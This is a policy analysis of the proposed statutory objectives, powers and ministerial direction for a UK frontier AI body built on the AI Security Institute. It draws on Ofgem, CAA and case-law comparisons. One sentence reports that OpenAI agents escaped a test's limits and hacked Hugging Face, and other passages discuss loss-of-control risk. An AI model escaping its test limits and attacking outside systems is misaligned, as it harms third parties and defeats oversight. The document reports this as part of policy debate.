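# Statutory objectives and ministerial steers for a UK frontier AI body

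## What is the AI Security Institute today, and why is a founding statute being discussed?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often before release. AISI then tells ministers what those models could do if criminals used them or if people lost control of them. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Keir Starmer's government gave it its present name in February 2025. Ten other countries now have similar organisations, some of them built with British help (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). No Act of Parliament sets AISI's purpose or gives it any power over the companies whose models it tests.

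Two events in the autumn of 2026 made that gap a political issue. In September the White House asked American developers to keep new models away from AISI, which had no legal right to see them. In November a House of Commons committee reported that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. This is why a founding statute is being discussed. The Act would create a frontier AI body, either by putting AISI on a legal footing or by setting up a separate regulator.

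### What AISI does and who runs it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its purpose as "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Much of its work is testing. Researchers assess how much a model helps someone planning a cyber attack, how easily a user can get round a developer's safeguards, and whether a model can copy itself or carry out AI research unaided. They also look for remedies, and AISI has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Its testing software, Inspect, is open source, and several other national institutes use it.

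In mid-2026 AISI reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the Budget put another £500 million into a package covering frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement included no separate figure for AISI, so its share is unclear.

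AISI's leaders come from the security services, AI companies and investment. Ian Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, one of the companies whose models AISI tests, and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI in mid-2026. At the time, an interim director from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, ran AISI. By the end of November it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) directly to Downing Street.

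It is unclear which department AISI now belongs to. Until the summer of 2026 it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By early September a reorganisation of Whitehall had created a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the obvious successor to DSIT. But the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet and wrote to MPs that month from the Cabinet Office (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November AISI's website still listed it under DSIT. A public body normally has a sponsor department, which funds it and answers for it in Parliament. The new business and science department is most likely to take that role, while much of the political interest lies with the Cabinet Office and the prime minister.

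### Life without a statute

Parliament created Ofcom, the communications regulator, by an Act and wrote its functions into law, so a minister who wanted to remove one would have to go back to Parliament. AISI, by contrast, is an administrative arrangement with no legal personality apart from its department, and its staff are civil servants who answer to ministers. A minister can rename it, give it a new purpose, move it or close it by announcement. Parliament votes money to departments every year, but only in broad totals, so ministers could halve AISI's £66 million without asking MPs to approve the cut.

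An announcement by ministers cannot give AISI the power to demand a model, enter a laboratory or delay a release, because only legislation can require a private company to comply.

AISI's stated mission has changed several times in three years. When it launched in 2023, the government said the aim was to keep sudden leaps in AI from catching Britain, and people everywhere, off guard. *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing by Rough, notes that the government took "AI safety" to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. The government was then putting more emphasis on safety. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, conceded to a parliamentary committee that the tone of an earlier white paper had "stressed innovation perhaps at the expense of safety". He said much of the effort since had gone into the taskforce that became AISI.

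In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), a change that bears on its scope as well as its name. Parliament did not vote on the change because there was no Act to amend. A reference to growth then appeared in March 2026, when Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI works with the national security community "to ensure AI technology delivers on its potential for UK growth", while helping companies to assess and manage risks. AISI's description of itself a few months later does not mention growth. It is hard to call either account wrong, because there is no authoritative text to compare them with.

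AISI is given new tasks in the same way. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed it to publishing details of new international standards, and offered its expertise to other governments and to the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to support Britain's AI assurance industry as well, meaning the firms that check other companies' systems for a fee. They accept that this is outside AISI's current remit and that widening it would take "a conscious political decision", which is all that present arrangements require.

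Parliament's oversight of AISI is correspondingly weak. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. In September it wrote to Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, to complain that AISI had not confirmed the meeting after almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). AISI did give evidence on 13 October, on the last panel of a hearing that also included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Founding Acts commonly require a body to lay an annual report before Parliament, but AISI has no such duty.

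### Access by consent, and the 17 days without it

AISI sees unreleased models because developers choose to show them. The arrangement dates from Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where companies agreed to testing before release, but access was patchy from early on. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns about Politico reports that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models.

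Voluntary access can work very well. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI also says that working closely with companies shows it how they develop their models and lets it support their safety decisions. An inspector using a legal notice might learn less about this development work, because a notice can more easily compel a company to hand over a model than compel its engineers to talk freely about it.

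Less than three months later the arrangement faltered. Early in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. That made two models in a month that Anthropic had not submitted, as Kelly points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

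The White House's explanation was that it wanted to be sure US systems were secure before developers shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes a blunter reason in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*: "Because they're American companies".

On 11 October, seventeen days after the Politico story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give Britain early access without its objection, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays. The reversal allowed companies to share but did not oblige them to. AISI again depended, as it had in August, on the goodwill of developers, and now visibly on that of a foreign government as well.

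A statutory right of access might not have prevented all this, because the companies that build most of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give AISI some leverage. But a developer would then face a British legal duty that conflicted with an American request, and it could respond by releasing its model late in Britain or not at all.

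### The bill that did not arrive

Starmer's government took office in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It planned to make voluntary testing a legal requirement. In January 2025 ministers agreed with the Commons science committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said they would shortly publish a consultation on it (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). The plan then lapsed, and Starmer left office in July 2026 without passing such a law.

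The tone had changed by June 2026, when Lord Holmes, a peer who has pressed for AI legislation, obtained a short Lords debate on the subject. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, began with scientific innovation, public sector reform and productivity that would "drive economic growth". She then presented security and control as conditions for realising those benefits (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

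Events over the summer made that order of priorities harder to defend. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee found a "patchy and confused" legal landscape in which no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI. It also judged that the government had focused on growth, with some important steps on risk, especially around national security.

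Narayan's reply to a separate letter from MPs, dated 23 September, committed the government to very little. Narayan wrote that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people, and that it was considering the full range of possible interventions. A fortnight later, Breese (2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

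The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in Parliament, toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. In mid-October the government tabled a new clause that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect those companies and test their platforms. If the clause passes, Britain may gain powers over frontier developers before it has decided what a frontier AI body is for. Peers and campaigners have also drafted their own bills.

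### "Guardrails for growth"

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, makes the most substantial parliamentary case for legislation. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour party, which makes the report harder for ministers to dismiss as the work of the opposition.

The committee counted ten gaps. Four concern things that nobody in Britain can at present insist on:

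- access to models;
- independent verification of what companies claim about safety;
- evidence of safety before release;
- reports of serious incidents.

Three more concern control. Companies face too few limits on how they train, contain and use a model internally before release, safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can undo, and the state has no power to restrict or halt deployment. The last three are the lack of a definition of acceptable harm, inadequate liability and redress, and poor protection for whistleblowers.

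A testing institute could fill most of the first group with little more than a right to information. Halting deployment, however, requires formal decisions that a company can challenge in court, and someone who is accountable for the consequences when a decision turns out to be wrong.

The committee distinguishes AISI's work from regulation. It calls that work "invaluable" and wants to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation and recruitment that the work depends on. But the committee writes that AISI "is not a regulator", and that cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents or action when public and company assessments of safety differ. The last gap is the most important, because a developer could disagree with AISI's conclusion that a model is dangerous and release it anyway.

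The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, with tasks including the science of evaluation and the standardisation of safety tools. The think tank explicitly says AISI should not become a regulator. On that view, AISI needs a statute chiefly to secure its independence, whereas the Commons committee is more concerned with ensuring that some organisation has the necessary powers.

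Two passages in the committee's report matter particularly for drafting an Act. In the first, the committee writes that decisions on which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". That supports a substantial role for ministers, at least in setting thresholds, and fits uneasily with a wholly independent body.

The other argument is about growth. The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, and calculates that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The argument is that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, so growth depends on managing the risks. That is plausible for the economy over a decade, but much less helpful to an official who has to decide this month whether to delay a profitable model on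 uncertain evidence. The wording of an objective would matter in that kind of decision.

### Burnham's order of business

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. He read aloud two passages from a letter AISI had written the day before, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the second, AISI's directors wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also told him that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same article attributes to AISI the judgement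 that AI able to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, Burnham says those words as his own comment between the two quotations, so AISI's written position may be more guarded than the headlines suggested.

Burnham's answer was diplomatic in the first instance. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four principles:

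- humans keep control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories;
- AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair.

Asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not fully address the wider problem. The government has set no timetable for a domestic law, and it had stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators in its reply to the human rights committee ten days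 earlier.

There is a decent case for this sequence because the developers are mostly foreign, the September episode showed how much depends on Washington, and a British Act written in 2026 might clash with whatever the G20 agrees. But Burnham himself said that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. His third principle also needs a domestic institution behind it, because independent experts can check a developer only if someone has the right to give them access, and nobody in Britain currently has that right.

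The hearing also offered a small example of AISI's relationship with ministers. AISI's warning letter became public that afternoon because the prime minister asked AISI to publish it. Another prime minister might have preferred to keep it private, and no statute would have required AISI to publish it.

A founding Act would therefore have to set the body's objectives, for which safety, national security, innovation and growth are all candidates, and say how far ministers may direct the body in pursuing them. The answers may well differ between an institute that tests models and a regulator that can stop a release. An institute's objectives mostly determine what its researchers study, and the danger of ministerial control is that someone suppresses an inconvenient finding or never orders the test. A regulator's objectives can decide whether a company may sell a product, and that company could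 lobby a minister who has the power to direct the regulator.

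## What does an objective written into a statute do?

A statutory objective is an aim that Parliament requires a public body to pursue whenever it uses its powers. It limits the reasons for which officials may lawfully act, and it gives courts, auditors and MPs a standard to judge them by. British Acts word these objectives in several ways, some of which limit officials much more tightly than others.

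### Functions, powers, objectives and regards

A founding Act usually mixes four kinds of provision. A function is a job that Parliament gives the body. For example, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has the function of licensing energy companies. A power is a legal means of doing the job, such as demanding documents or imposing a fine. (Lawyers often use "functions" loosely, to cover powers and duties as well.) An objective is what the body must try to achieve through its functions and powers. A duty to have regard is weaker than an objective, because the body must consider a matter properly before it decides but may then decide against it.

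Suppose an Act set up a frontier AI body with the function of testing models and the power to serve a notice on a developer to get access to an unreleased model. The Act might make protecting the public from serious harm the body's objective and require it to have regard to the effect on innovation. An official could then serve the notice only for a reason connected with protecting the public. The official would also have to consider the burden on the developer, but could go ahead even if the burden was heavy.

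An objective does not add any powers. If Parliament gave AISI a safety objective and nothing else, developers could still withhold their models.

The Institute for Government's *Parliament and regulators* (2024) points out that only Parliament can set a regulator's statutory objectives. Only Parliament, therefore, can change their order. A sponsor department can publish a strategic steer about what it wants a regulator to emphasise, but according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026), regulators take account of the steer "while delivering their statutory duties". A steer can therefore influence only the choices that those duties leave open.

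### How the usual wordings rank

The table ranks the wordings by how much each limits the body's choice when two aims conflict. The order is an inference from the texts, since no Act or court has set one. The examples come from the Electricity Act 1989, the Transport Act 2000 and the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024).

| Wording | Example | What the body must do when aims collide |
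|---|---|---|
| Sole or principal objective | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must promote competition for the benefit of consumers; Ofgem must protect existing and future consumers | Choose whatever it thinks will best serve the objective |
| Duty with express priority | The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) must maintain a high standard of safety in air traffic services | Meet the priority duty first, then weigh the rest |
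| Secondary objective | The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, must facilitate competition | Pursue it as far as the main objectives allow |
| Duty to have regard | Many regulators must have regard to the desirability of economic growth | Consider it, then decide freely |
| Unranked list | The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, has several general duties of equal standing | Strike its own balance |

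An unranked list comes last in the table, even though each item may be a full duty, because the body can nearly always find one that supports what it wants to do. The two Acts show why the top two places are closer than the table suggests.

Section 3A of the Electricity Act makes it Ofgem's principal objective "to protect the interests of existing and future consumers". Ofgem must act in the way that it "considers is best calculated" to further that objective. It must also have regard to whether supply meets reasonable demand, whether licence holders can finance their activities, sustainable development, and the interests of people who are disabled, chronically sick, of pensionable age, poor or living in the countryside. These requirements take priority over Ofgem's duties to promote efficiency, secure a diverse long-term supply and protect the public from the dangers of electricity.

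Ofgem's duties rank public safety below consumers' interests, but the Health and Safety Executive also deals with electrical safety, and Ofgem must consult it and take its advice into account. Nobody in Britain has the equivalent job for frontier AI, so a drafter who copied the Ofgem model would have to rank safety higher.

Ofgem still has one principal objective, but that objective has also become broader. The Act now defines consumers' interests "taken as a whole" to include security of supply and the government's compliance with its climate targets, and does not rank the two. A government could add growth to an AI body's objective in the same way, by defining the public interest broadly, without changing the wording of the objective itself.

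The Transport Act takes a different approach. Under section 2, the CAA must regulate air traffic services "so as to maintain a high standard of safety", and that duty has "priority" over the duties that follow it. The lower duties are:

- to further the interests of aircraft operators, aerodromes, passengers and owners of cargo;
- to promote efficiency and economy;
- to make sure that licence holders do not find it unduly difficult to finance their activities;
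- to take account of international obligations that ministers notify to the CAA;
- to take account of ministers' guidance on environmental objectives.

Parliament did not rank these five. If they conflict, the CAA applies them in the way it thinks reasonable, "having regard to them as a whole". The same section therefore contains both one of the strongest arrangements in the table and the weakest.

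The CAA's safety duty sets a floor. The CAA must maintain a high standard of safety, though not necessarily the highest attainable, and once it has done so it can give weight to cost and efficiency. Ofgem has no such floor and must always consider what would serve consumers best. A floor looks like the better model for a body that will have to allow some risky products, provided that someone can define a high standard of AI safety.

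Ministers' environmental guidance is also on the lower list, so a minister cannot use it to reduce the standard of safety. Parliament also used this design in the same Act for decisions about the layout of airspace, as the CAA's *Legislative framework to airspace change* explains.

### What judges do with an objective

The leading case is *R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Dairy farmers in south-east England wanted a larger premium over other regions, because the existing one dated from a time when transport cost much less. The Milk Marketing Board set the prices, and most of its members came from regions that would lose money if the premium rose. Under an Act of 1958, the minister could refer complaints about the board to a committee of investigation. The minister refused to refer the farmers' complaint,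 and an official told them that the Act gave the minister "unfettered discretion".

The judges ruled for the farmers. Lord Reid reasoned that Parliament must have granted the discretion so that ministers would use it "to promote the policy and objects of the Act". Courts determine those objects as a question of law, by reading the Act as a whole. The minister's refusal to refer the complaint had denied the farmers a safeguard that Parliament meant them to have. But Lord Reid accepted that once the committee had reported, the minister could weigh the public interest and decline to act, and would answer for that decision in Parliament rather than in court.

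The Padfield rule applies to all local and public authorities, as Dobson notes in *Threads of Steel*. It would therefore bind a frontier AI body as well as any minister with powers under its Act. If the Act's only objective were safety, the body could not use its right of access to collect commercial intelligence for British AI companies. If the Act also included a growth objective, the body's lawyers could at least argue that this use was lawful.

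The rule could also protect the body from ministers. In the milk case, officials had told the farmers that the minister would bear in mind that, if the committee upheld the complaint, people would expect the minister to act on it. If the Act made clear that testing AI models was part of the body's purpose, a minister who blocked a test for fear of having to act on the result would be open to a similar challenge.

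Courts ask much less of a body that only has to have regard to something. The best evidence concerns the growth duty in section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015. The law firm Bates Wells found only one significant reported case on it. In that case, in 2020, the housing provider Inclusion Housing challenged a decision by the Regulator of Social Housing, which had not specifically mentioned the duty. The High Court held that the duty "was not intended to preclude regulatory action" that the regulator considered necessary in the public interest. The judge added that even if the omission was an error of law, it was "practically certain" that the regulator would have reached the same result.

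Bates Wells conclude that a regulator that gives growth some thought, and records that it did, is unlikely to lose on this ground unless it acts wholly disproportionately. They contrast the growth duty with the slightly stronger duty in equality law to have "due regard" to matters such as eliminating discrimination. Courts have given that duty modest weight. A single case is weak authority, and a judge might take a stricter view of a duty in the body's own founding Act, but the words "have regard to" probably won't stop a determined regulator.

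### Why regulators usually win, and who could sue them

Judicial review is the procedure for challenging a public body's decision in court. The court's role "is to resolve questions of law", as the High Court said in *Wildfish Conservation v Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*. How much extra cost a gain in safety justifies is not normally a question of law, but it becomes one if the regulator has misread its Act, ignored something it had to consider or reached a conclusion that no reasonable regulator could reach.

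The wording of a duty often gives the regulator further protection from legal challenge. Ofgem must do what it "considers" best for consumers, so a challenger who shows only that another decision would have been better has not shown that Ofgem broke the law. The CAA's safety duty does not include the word "considers", so on a plain reading a court could ask whether the CAA had in fact maintained a high standard of safety, although a judge would probably still defer to its expertise on what counts as high.

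Recent claimants against regulators have a poor record. In 2006 the High Court ruled for the rail regulator against the train company GNER in a dispute over track access charges (Oxera's *Open access*, 2006). In 2022 a campaign group, Wild Justice, argued that Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, had failed to act on sewage discharges. The judge found all four of its grounds unarguable and refused to let the case proceed (Local Government Lawyer's *High Court refuses permission for legal challenge*). Another group, River Action, got permission in June 2025 to challenge Ofwat's latest price review (Leigh Day's *Green light for River Action legal challenge against Ofwat over water bills*), but lost. It objected to the conditions Ofwat had attached to money for improving storm overflows, in a review that allowed companies to spend up to £104 billion (Solicitors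 Journal's *River Action UK v Ofwat*).

These cases also show who can sue. A claimant needs a sufficient interest in the decision and the court's permission to bring the claim. Regulated companies have an obvious interest, as in the High Court case *South East Water Limited -v- Water Services Regulation Authority (Ofwat)* (2026). So do companies that object to how a regulator has treated their competitors, as GNER did. Judges often accept campaign groups as claimants too.

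A frontier AI body could expect legal claims from developers whose models it had delayed, rivals who thought they had been treated unequally, and campaigners who thought it had done too little. The developers would have by far the most money to spend on lawyers. A duty to have regard to innovation or growth would give them an extra argument, though a weak one if judges followed the Inclusion Housing case. Campaigners would often be challenging a failure to act, as Wild Justice did, and a duty that expressly gave safety priority would help them more than one that listed safety among many considerations.

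### The effects outside court

Courts review few of a body's decisions. An objective more often affects how the body spends its money and staff time, and what others ask it to account for.

A statutory objective gives a chief executive who wants a bigger budget an argument to put to the sponsor department, that the body cannot meet a legal duty without one. AISI's directors have no such duty. A manager can also use the objective to put one project ahead of another. Marcus Bokkerink, then chair of the CMA, told the Lords committee that having a single duty gave the authority "consistency of purpose". Dame Meg Hillier, who chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, said that regulators with too many duties concentrate on whatever is urgent or in the news and pay less attention to running the organisation.

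Staffing also depends on factors other than a body's objectives. The UK government's *Ofgem Review* (2026) reports that Ofgem had 890 full-time staff in 2014/15 and 2,110 ten years later. Staff numbers grew particularly after the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022, but governments had also asked Ofgem to run environmental and social schemes, which the review says diluted its focus. Those schemes were functions rather than objectives, and a body can drift far from its objective if ministers keep giving it new functions.

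Regulators commonly report each year against their statutory objectives. Ofgem's annual report, published in July 2026, covers its progress against its objectives (Ofgem, 2026). The government wants future reports to show more clearly how far Ofgem has met its duties, and plans an independent audit every five years, with the first by 2028. Weaker duties are easier to leave out of annual reports. Bates Wells found that only the CAA seemed to have reported regularly on what it was doing to encourage growth.

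Even a weak duty can attract attention in Parliament. The growth duty has achieved little in court, yet the National Audit Office discussed it in January 2026, and the Public Accounts Committee published a report on the subject, *Regulating for growth* (2026), in June. A written objective lets a select committee ask a chief executive whether the body has met it, and makes a vague answer harder to give. But MPs have limited time for this. The Institute for Government found little appetite among them for more routine scrutiny of regulators, and the Lords committee called existing scrutiny reactive and piecemeal.

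An objective offers less protection to the people who run a body. John Penrose, then an MP, told the Lords committee that a short, clear list of priorities would help senior officials to "speak truth to power". The CMA had only one objective, yet in early 2025, soon after the prime minister asked regulators for ideas to promote growth, ministers removed Bokkerink as its chair and published a strategic steer on how the CMA should contribute to growth.

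### Do long lists of duties make objectives meaningless?

Some people who have worked with regulators think statutory objectives have become close to worthless because governments keep adding to them. Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, writes that officials once tried to count the duties of Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, and gave up at 400. Former chief executives of Ofwat and Ofgem told Carr that they had so many duties that they could effectively do whatever they wanted, since at least one duty would always justify it.

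This is second-hand, and Carr has a declared interest, having spent three years on proposals for a different bill to reform regulators. But other witnesses told the Lords committee much the same. Lord Tyrie, a former chair of the CMA, said that with too many objectives "cherry-picking is inevitable". In an earlier inquiry, the committee had found that the Office for Students' unranked duties left the regulator "a large degree of freedom in choosing what to focus on".

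So a long list of objectives tends to give a regulator more discretion, which is presumably the opposite of what each minister who added to it intended. It also helps anyone who wants to put pressure on the regulator. A developer that wanted a quick release could cite the duty on innovation, a minister could cite the duty on growth, and the head of the body could give in to either without breaking the law.

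Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, put the opposing view to the Lords committee: "the business of regulation is holding competing objectives in the right balance". Deleting a duty from an Act does not remove the underlying conflict. A frontier AI body would have to choose between caution and speed even if its Act mentioned only one of them, but Parliament can decide in advance which should normally take priority.

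An express ranking can help a regulator choose between its objectives. Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of Ofcom, told the committee that the regulator's top priority was the interests of consumers and citizens, followed by many secondary objectives and matters to have regard to. She found that this order helped with difficult decisions, even though the list was long. The CAA's ranking is clearer still. Air traffic safety would remain its first obligation even if Parliament added to its paperwork with more duties lower down.

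Ofgem is a harder case, because its objectives have always been ranked. The number of its primary duties still roughly tripled between 2000 and 2023, and people in the industry told the government's review that competing objectives hindered its decisions. Thirty energy suppliers failed in the 2021–22 crisis, even though Ofgem's principal objective was to protect consumers. The review concluded that having a single overriding objective had made it harder for Ofgem to plan for the long term, for example by supporting network investment that would have saved consumers money later. In April 2026 the government announced that it would replace the principal objective with three equal ones, covering consumers, net zero and growth. The change needs legislation.

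That evidence is a stronger argument against ranking a broad objective first than against ranking objectives at all. Ofgem's objective already covers future consumers, so the Act did not forbid early investment. But "the interests of consumers" includes both lower bills now and lower bills in ten years, and ranking it first does not settle which matters more. The safety of air traffic is a much narrower objective. An express ranking is therefore likely to work for an AI body only if its first objective is about as narrow. If that objective were something like "beneficial AI", the dispute over priorities would become a dispute over what the objective means.

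If a statute gives a regulator's objectives equal weight, someone other than Parliament must decide which prevails when they conflict. For Ofgem, ministers will do this through a new strategy and policy statement, which will set the outcomes Ofgem must seek to further and guide it on trade-offs. If Parliament did not rank a frontier AI body's objectives, ministers would probably do so through similar documents, and a new government could reverse the ranking without passing an Act.

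## Should the main objective be safety, national security or both?

Safety and national security overlap heavily in frontier AI. A body with either as its main objective would test whether a model helps people to make weapons or break into computer networks. The choice between them matters more for accidents, harm to individual users and discrimination. It also affects how closely the body would work with the intelligence agencies and ministers, and how much it would publish. An Act should probably make public safety the main objective, limit it to serious harm, and make clear that it includes threats to national security.

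### What each word would cover

Neither "safety" nor "national security" has a settled meaning. British Acts generally leave "national security" undefined, and judges read it broadly. Rough describes the government's interpretation of AI safety as covering both accidental and deliberate harm, which is wide enough to include almost anything that goes wrong. The table gives the most natural reading of each objective, though a court might set some of the boundaries differently.

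| Harm | National security objective | Public safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Yes, if it threatens the state or essential services | Yes, if people could get hurt; doubtful if they lose only money or data |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Only if the consequences are grave enough | Yes |
| Harm to a user, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm | No | Yes, if the Act counts psychological harm |
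| Discrimination | No | Not on an ordinary reading |
| Wider social harm, such as loss of trust in information | Mainly where a hostile state is behind it | Mostly no |
| Espionage and theft of models | Yes | Only if the theft could lead to people getting hurt |

A "safety" objective might not cover every cyber attack. The threat is growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. An attack that shuts a hospital is plainly a matter of public safety, but one that empties bank accounts may injure nobody. A drafter who chose "safety" would therefore have to say that harm includes serious economic damage.

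Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot reliably stop it. This can happen without an attacker or anyone else intending harm, so it does not fit easily within national security. Officials could still treat it as a national security matter by arguing that the consequences might be catastrophic for the country, but they would have to make that argument before a catastrophe, and perhaps about an incident that had done no damage.

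Espionage is the main threat that a safety objective would not cover. If a foreign agency stole a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the theft might hurt nobody for years, but Britain would still want to prevent it.

### The 2025 change of name

AISI began with a wide remit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) put both safety and security in scope and named four priorities for testing: capabilities that malicious people could exploit, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included psychological harm, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy.

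Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, described a narrower remit in a written statement to MPs on 24 February 2025 (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said the institute dealt with serious risks that had security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", he said. A new team would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

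"Security" in this statement is broader than national security. Kyle listed safeguarding national security "alongside" protecting citizens from crime, and few people would call an ordinary fraud a threat to national security. If Parliament made national security the body's only objective, its remit could be narrower than AISI's is now. Loss of control also remained part of AISI's work after the name change. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that risks could come "from the models themselves", and said that AISI would be critical to dealing with them.

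The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope without making clear who would take over that work. The timing also looked political to some, since Britain, like the United States, had declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration earlier that month. Kyle said the new name better described priorities that the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, in which effects on society were one of the four priorities, though it may be a fair account of how staff spent their time.

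Kyle said other parts of the department dealt with bias, through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance. A team of about a hundred specialists has to choose what to work on, and those who can test a model on pathogens may not be the right people to judge whether a recruitment tool is biased. But a minister can end a grant scheme as easily as rename an institute, so when AISI stopped covering bias in 2025, the people it affects got no firm guarantee that the rest of the department would continue to.

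### What a national security objective brings with it

The best argument for a national security objective is that testers need access to secrets. To judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work, a tester needs information that the state does not publish. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments could run such tests. Kyle's statement committed AISI to working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, which is part of GCHQ) and the wider national security community. Those organisations can lend it cleared staff as well as information.

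A national security objective may also attract funding. In September 2026 Narayan told MPs that the Defence Investment Plan included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents with AI agents. The second programme would presumably deal with accidents as well as attacks, even though a defence plan funds it.

AISI had access to secret information, however, when it was called the Safety Institute. Parliament could let the body receive classified material and borrow intelligence staff without making national security its main objective.

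A safety body could also withhold information under two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The first allows any public authority to withhold information where national security requires it, if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The second covers information that comes from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, and has no public interest test. Information about tests carried out jointly with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, would probably fall under the second exemption. The more closely the body worked with GCHQ, the less the public could find out about its work, whatever its objective. A national security objective would encourage further secrecy and make it harder for anyone inside the body to argue for publication.

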